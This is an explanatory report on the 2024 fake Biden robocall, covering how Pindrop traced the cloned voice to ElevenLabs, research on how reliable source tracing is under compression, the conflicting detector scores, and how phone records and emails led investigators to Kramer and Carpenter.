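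On the collection that Pindrop used in 2025, Neamtu and colleagues' software had an error rate of 3.36 per cent, which the paper compares with Pindrop's 8.3 per cent. The two rates measure different errors, because Pindrop counted unknown clips that its software accepted, while Neamtu and colleagues counted known clips that theirs rejected. Their software may well be better, but we can't tell by how much from this comparison.

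Khan and colleagues' best system is easier to compare with Pindrop's because they used Pindrop's definition and the same 43 unknown systems. It named known systems correctly 97.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.5 per cent for Pindrop's best network, but it accepted 10.4 per cent of unknown clips, slightly more than Pindrop's network did.

Results vary widely with the choice of unknown engines. Negroni and colleagues used 11 newly released families and rejected 68.8 per cent of their clips on average, with rates for individual families ranging from 2.4 per cent for Veena to 94.2 per cent for MiniCPM-o-2.6. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular missing engine, which may be closely related to one on the list.

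*Bridging Attribution and Open-Set Detection using Graph-Augmented Instance Learning in Synthetic Speech* (Akhtar, Girish and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which ElevenLabs and another commercial engine, PlayHT, were left out of the training data. The best system's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent in the ordinary test to 88.9 per cent in this one, and its equal error rate rose from 4.3 to 14.8 per cent. The paper does not give separate results for ElevenLabs. Pindrop's task was easier in one respect, because ElevenLabs was on its list of engines. The danger in the robocall case was that an unlisted engine might be mistaken for ElevenLabs.

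Forensic work may also need far stricter thresholds than these tests use. Firc and colleagues tested software that compares two clips and decides whether the same system made both. They set its threshold so that it wrongly matched only 0.1 per cent of unrelated pairs. On a collection it had not been trained on, it then found only about 1 per cent of the true matches, so software held to that standard would almost never link a recording to an engine.

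### Tracing an engine in damaged audio

Most of these tests used clean recordings, and source tracing can fail badly on audio that still sounds fine. The coarser rounding that Li and colleagues tested was mostly inaudible, but it made their two programs lose 29.9 and 48.2 per cent of their correct answers. The losses varied widely between the ten speech generators, so an average would not reliably show how well ElevenLabs' traces survive. This robustness test did not simulate a phone call.

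Shi (2026), in *Clean Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Provenance Robustness*, studied compression and fixed most of the analysis plan before seeing any results. Two classifiers trained on clean audio to identify text-to-speech systems had F1 scores of 98.2 and 97.1 per cent. Strong MP3 compression, at 8 kilobits per second, lowered the first classifier's score by 53.5 points. The second lost 61.0 points with Opus, a format common in internet calls, at 6 kilobits per second. Some milder settings barely lowered the scores. A reduced version of the classifier from Neamtu and colleagues lost up to 63.0 points, despite its excellent results on clean audio.

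One of Shi's tests came closer to the conditions of a telephone line by removing everything above 4,000 Hz. Accuracy dropped by 14.8 points more than expected from the measured loss of sound quality. This is consistent with the work of Negroni and colleagues, whose software relied mainly on sound above 3,000 Hz to identify 86 per cent of the engine families it was trained to recognise. An ordinary phone line carries only the lowest part of that range.

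Shi found no earlier study measuring how different kinds and strengths of compression affect source tracing. If that is right, Pindrop had no published benchmark in January 2024. Its software may have performed much better than Shi's classifiers, which were trained only on clean audio. In their 2025 paper, Klein and colleagues added compression and echoes to the training clips. For unknown systems without a shared voice, this reduced the share of accepted clips from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent. Pindrop may also train its commercial software on phone calls, but neither of its two papers tests source tracing on them.

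## What confirmed the match, and how the makers were found

Outsiders could not run Pindrop's software, but ElevenLabs offered a free speech classifier that estimates how likely it is that ElevenLabs' software made a clip. The classifier gave the robocall 2 or 84 per cent, depending on which copy of the recording was tested.

### The outside checks

Bloomberg obtained the call from the New Hampshire attorney general's office on 22 January, three days before Pindrop named ElevenLabs. Murphy and colleagues report that this copy scored 2 per cent. The version that Pindrop's researchers had cleaned and given to Bloomberg scored 84 per cent. Tuquero (2024) tested the attorney general's copy again in March for *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It again scored 2 per cent, which the classifier labelled "very unlikely".

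Others also named ElevenLabs. On 26 January, WIRED reported that Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had at first doubted Pindrop's conclusion, but that his team agreed with it after analysing the audio. Siwei Lyu, the University at Buffalo researcher, told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs' software had probably made the recording. NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him to make the fake* (2024) mentions that an analysis by the broadcaster also pointed to ElevenLabs, but does not describe the method.

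| Who checked | Copy of the recording | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Attorney general's | ElevenLabs' classifier | 2 per cent |
| Bloomberg | Cleaned by Pindrop | ElevenLabs' classifier | 84 per cent |
| PolitiFact | Attorney general's | ElevenLabs' classifier | 2 per cent |
| Lyu | Not stated | ElevenLabs' classifier | Probably ElevenLabs |
| Farid's team | Supplied by Pindrop | Its own analysis | Probably ElevenLabs |
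| NBC News | Not stated | Not stated | ElevenLabs |

These checks overlap a good deal. Bloomberg and PolitiFact got their 2 per cent from the same tool and apparently the same file, so the second result adds little to the first. Lyu also used that tool, probably on a different copy from the attorney general's, which would have scored 2 per cent. Murphy and colleagues don't say where he got his copy or what score he saw. If it was Pindrop's cleaned version, he was repeating Bloomberg's second test.

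WIRED and Farid's team both worked with audio from Pindrop, so the Berkeley analysis could not have revealed a problem that Pindrop had introduced while preparing the audio. The analysis is still useful because it tested Pindrop's conclusion with a separate method, and because Farid had expected a different answer.

### Why the scores were so different

A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum wrote that the classifier could recognise the company's audio only in a raw file straight from the engine. Balasubramaniyan told Bloomberg the same thing and added that the recordings of the call had lost some of their metadata. Lyu told PolitiFact that compressing a file can destroy the traces that detectors look for.

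None of this fully explains the 84 per cent, because Pindrop's cleaned version also came from a recording of a phone call, not a raw file. Perhaps background noise and silence had obscured traces that survived the call, and the classifier detected them once Pindrop removed the noise.

The cleaning itself may have raised the score. In the test reported in *AUDDT*, enhancement software made one detector classify most real speech as fake. Someone could test this by applying Pindrop's cleaning to genuine phone recordings of Biden and to phone recordings of Biden clones from other engines, then running them all through ElevenLabs' classifier. If those scored low, the 84 per cent would be strong evidence. Murphy and colleagues report no such comparison.

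The low score is weak evidence against ElevenLabs in any case. Suppose the classifier recognises 20 per cent of the company's clips after a phone call and wrongly recognises 1 per cent of other clips. A high score would then multiply the odds that ElevenLabs made the recording by 20, while a low score would multiply them by 80/99, or about 0.8, which barely changes them. These percentages are invented, but a low score is weak evidence from any tool that misses most of the clips it is meant to detect. The missing comparison matters because if cleaning raised the rate of false matches from 1 to 20 per cent, a high score would not be evidence for ElevenLabs.

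PolitiFact tried three other tools on the attorney general's copy:

- **AI or Not** classified the voice as "likely human". Its chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, blamed noise in the recording.
- **DeepFake-O-Meter**, from Lyu's laboratory, gave a 69.7 per cent likelihood that AI had generated the audio.
- **PlayHT**'s classifier showed an error message at every attempt.

Bloomberg got better results from other detectors, which flagged the voice as fake but could not identify the engine. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose group had tested 14 free or off-the-shelf detectors, told Tuquero that he could not recommend any of them. Someone relying on public tools in January 2024 could easily have concluded that ElevenLabs had nothing to do with the call, or even that the voice was real.

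### How ElevenLabs found the account

Audio analysis could trace the recording to ElevenLabs but not to a particular customer, because the traces that Pindrop looks for come from the engine, which many people use. Finding the person who made the recording required searching ElevenLabs' records.

ElevenLabs' records probably made the search fairly easy. The company required a credit card for voice cloning, according to Murphy and colleagues, so it should have had payment details for whoever cloned Biden's voice. News outlets had also published the wording of the call by 22 January. If ElevenLabs kept the text customers submitted, an employee could have searched it for a distinctive sentence from the call without analysing any audio.

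A single unnamed source told Bloomberg that ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings that week, traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account. ElevenLabs told Bloomberg that it could not comment on specific incidents. Bloomberg could not establish whether the company had given the payment details to the New Hampshire authorities.

Given the order of events, Pindrop's finding plausibly led to the ban, but the source did not say that ElevenLabs would have missed the account without it. The robocall had been national news since 22 January and ElevenLabs was an obvious suspect, so the company may already have been searching. Pindrop at least gave it a specific reason to look, and made a public accusation that was hard to ignore. Klein, the Pindrop engineer, claims more broadly that the result allowed journalists, fact-checkers and law enforcement to investigate further, but he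 does not mention the ban.

Paul Carpenter, who made the recording, later showed NBC that ElevenLabs had closed his account. The company cited "unusual activity" and did not mention Biden, so its message alone would prove little. But Carpenter said the company closed the account days after NBC broke the story, which fits Bloomberg's report.

Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah write in *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center* that ElevenLabs "has said it deactivated the account associated with the fake Biden call", but they do not quote or date the statement. If their description is accurate, ElevenLabs had in effect acknowledged that its software made the recording. That would be much better evidence for Pindrop's answer than any of the audio checks, because ElevenLabs could consult its records instead of relying on a degraded phone recording.

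### The man who made the recording

Carpenter told NBC News that Steve Kramer had hired him and that he made the audio with ElevenLabs in less than 20 minutes. It cost him $1, and he received $150. He had already made two imitations of Senator Lindsey Graham for Kramer, and he said he believed Kramer was working for the people whose voices Carpenter copied.

He demonstrated the process for NBC by cloning a reporter's voice instead of Biden's, to avoid breaking ElevenLabs' rules on unauthorised cloning. He also shared what he said was the original audio file, and NBC found that it appeared to be a complete, higher-quality version of the call it had reported on. According to the forum moderator, ElevenLabs' classifier needed this kind of file. Running the file through the classifier would have been the obvious test, but NBC does not say whether it did so.

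Carpenter's account warranted caution because he performs as a magician and has staged stunts to provoke people. Pindrop's identification of ElevenLabs had also been public for four weeks when he came forward, so anyone pretending to have made the recording would have known to name the company.

But Carpenter showed reporters text messages from Kramer, call logs and two Venmo payments from an account in the name of Kramer's father. On the morning NBC broke the story, Kramer had texted him a link to it with the message "Shhhhhhh". The $1 also matches the price Tuquero gives for ElevenLabs' cheapest paid plan. Three days after Carpenter went public, Kramer confirmed paying him $150 for the recording, according to Fortune (2024).

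Emails that the FCC subpoenaed from Kramer show that Carpenter made the recording. Kramer sent him the script at 8:57 a.m. on 20 January, the day before the calls, and Carpenter sent back two versions of the audio at 10:13. Carpenter had told NBC that he deleted their correspondence at Kramer's request, but Kramer evidently kept his copies.

The evidence about the software is a little weaker. Besides the audio checks, it consists of Carpenter's word, his demonstration, the closed account and the statement that CNN attributes to ElevenLabs. Together these are convincing, especially as Carpenter had no obvious reason to lie about which program he used. The written script also fits Pindrop's conclusion that the voice was generated from text, although someone could have read a script aloud for voice conversion software.

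In its order, the FCC states as fact that Carpenter, whom it calls "Individual-1", used software from ElevenLabs' website. The footnote for that sentence cites only Pindrop's blog post and NBC's story. Elsewhere the order draws on material from Kramer, Carpenter, the calling company's partner and a telephone industry group, but it cites no records from ElevenLabs. The FCC was therefore repeating existing evidence about which software was used, and its order shouldn't count as another independent check.

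### The trail through the telephone companies

Investigators can trace a call even when its caller ID is false, by asking each phone company which customer or company handed it the call. Kramer told Carpenter that nobody could trace the robocall because its caller ID was false, according to a declaration by Carpenter that the FCC cites.

The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that traces illegal robocalls, did this for the New Hampshire calls. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which concerns the phone company Lingo Telecom, describes how the trail ran:

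1. Lingo had put many of the calls onto the public telephone network. Its records showed 3,978 of the 9,581 calls.
2. Lingo identified Life Corp. as the customer that had sent it the calls.
3. Life replied that Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, had used its equipment.
4. Voice Broadcasting's client was Kramer.

The FCC's source for the last step is Life's 7 February reply to a subpoena, so investigators seem to have had Kramer's name 16 days before Carpenter spoke publicly. They found it without analysing the voice, and no step in the trace the FCC describes required knowing which engine was used. The phone records led to Kramer, who ordered the calls, but contained no information about who made the audio. Carpenter told Tolan and colleagues on 23 February that the authorities had not contacted him.

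Lingo's handling of the calls had made the false number look more trustworthy. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that puts a call onto the network adds a digital signature showing how far it vouches for the caller ID. Lingo gave all 3,978 calls the highest rating, which means that a company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. But Lingo had relied on a one-page form from 2021, in which Life promised to make such checks itself. The FCC found that the rating made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious.

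Emails connect Carpenter's audio to the calls that voters received. Pindrop's analysis could not have made that connection, nor could the phone records alone. On 19 January, according to the FCC's order, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting for a robocall on Sunday night. The next day he sent a list of voters, with instructions to start at 6:15 p.m., and about half an hour later he sent the audio file. On Sunday he supplied the number to display as the caller ID.

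Lingo settled with the FCC for $1 million, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). That November a federal court ordered him to pay three voters a total of $22,500, as proposed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December that he was refusing to pay either that or the FCC's $6 million fine.

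### When there may be no account to suspend

Pindrop has attributed other fakes since then. Klein writes that Pindrop traced an imitation of Elon Musk's voice to ElevenLabs and told the company so that it could investigate. As in the Biden case, an audio match led Pindrop to a company with customer records. Klein does not say whether ElevenLabs found the maker or confirmed the match.

The Kamala Harris fake that Pindrop traced to TorToise was a harder case. TorToise is open-source software, so if the maker had run it privately, no company would have had an account to suspend or a payment record to search. A website built on TorToise could have kept records, but investigators would first have had to identify it.

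A privately run engine would have made less difference to the Biden investigation, because the phone companies' records would still have led investigators to Kramer, and his emails would have led them to Carpenter. Investigators of a video posted online would have no phone companies to question, so they would have to start with whoever uploaded it.
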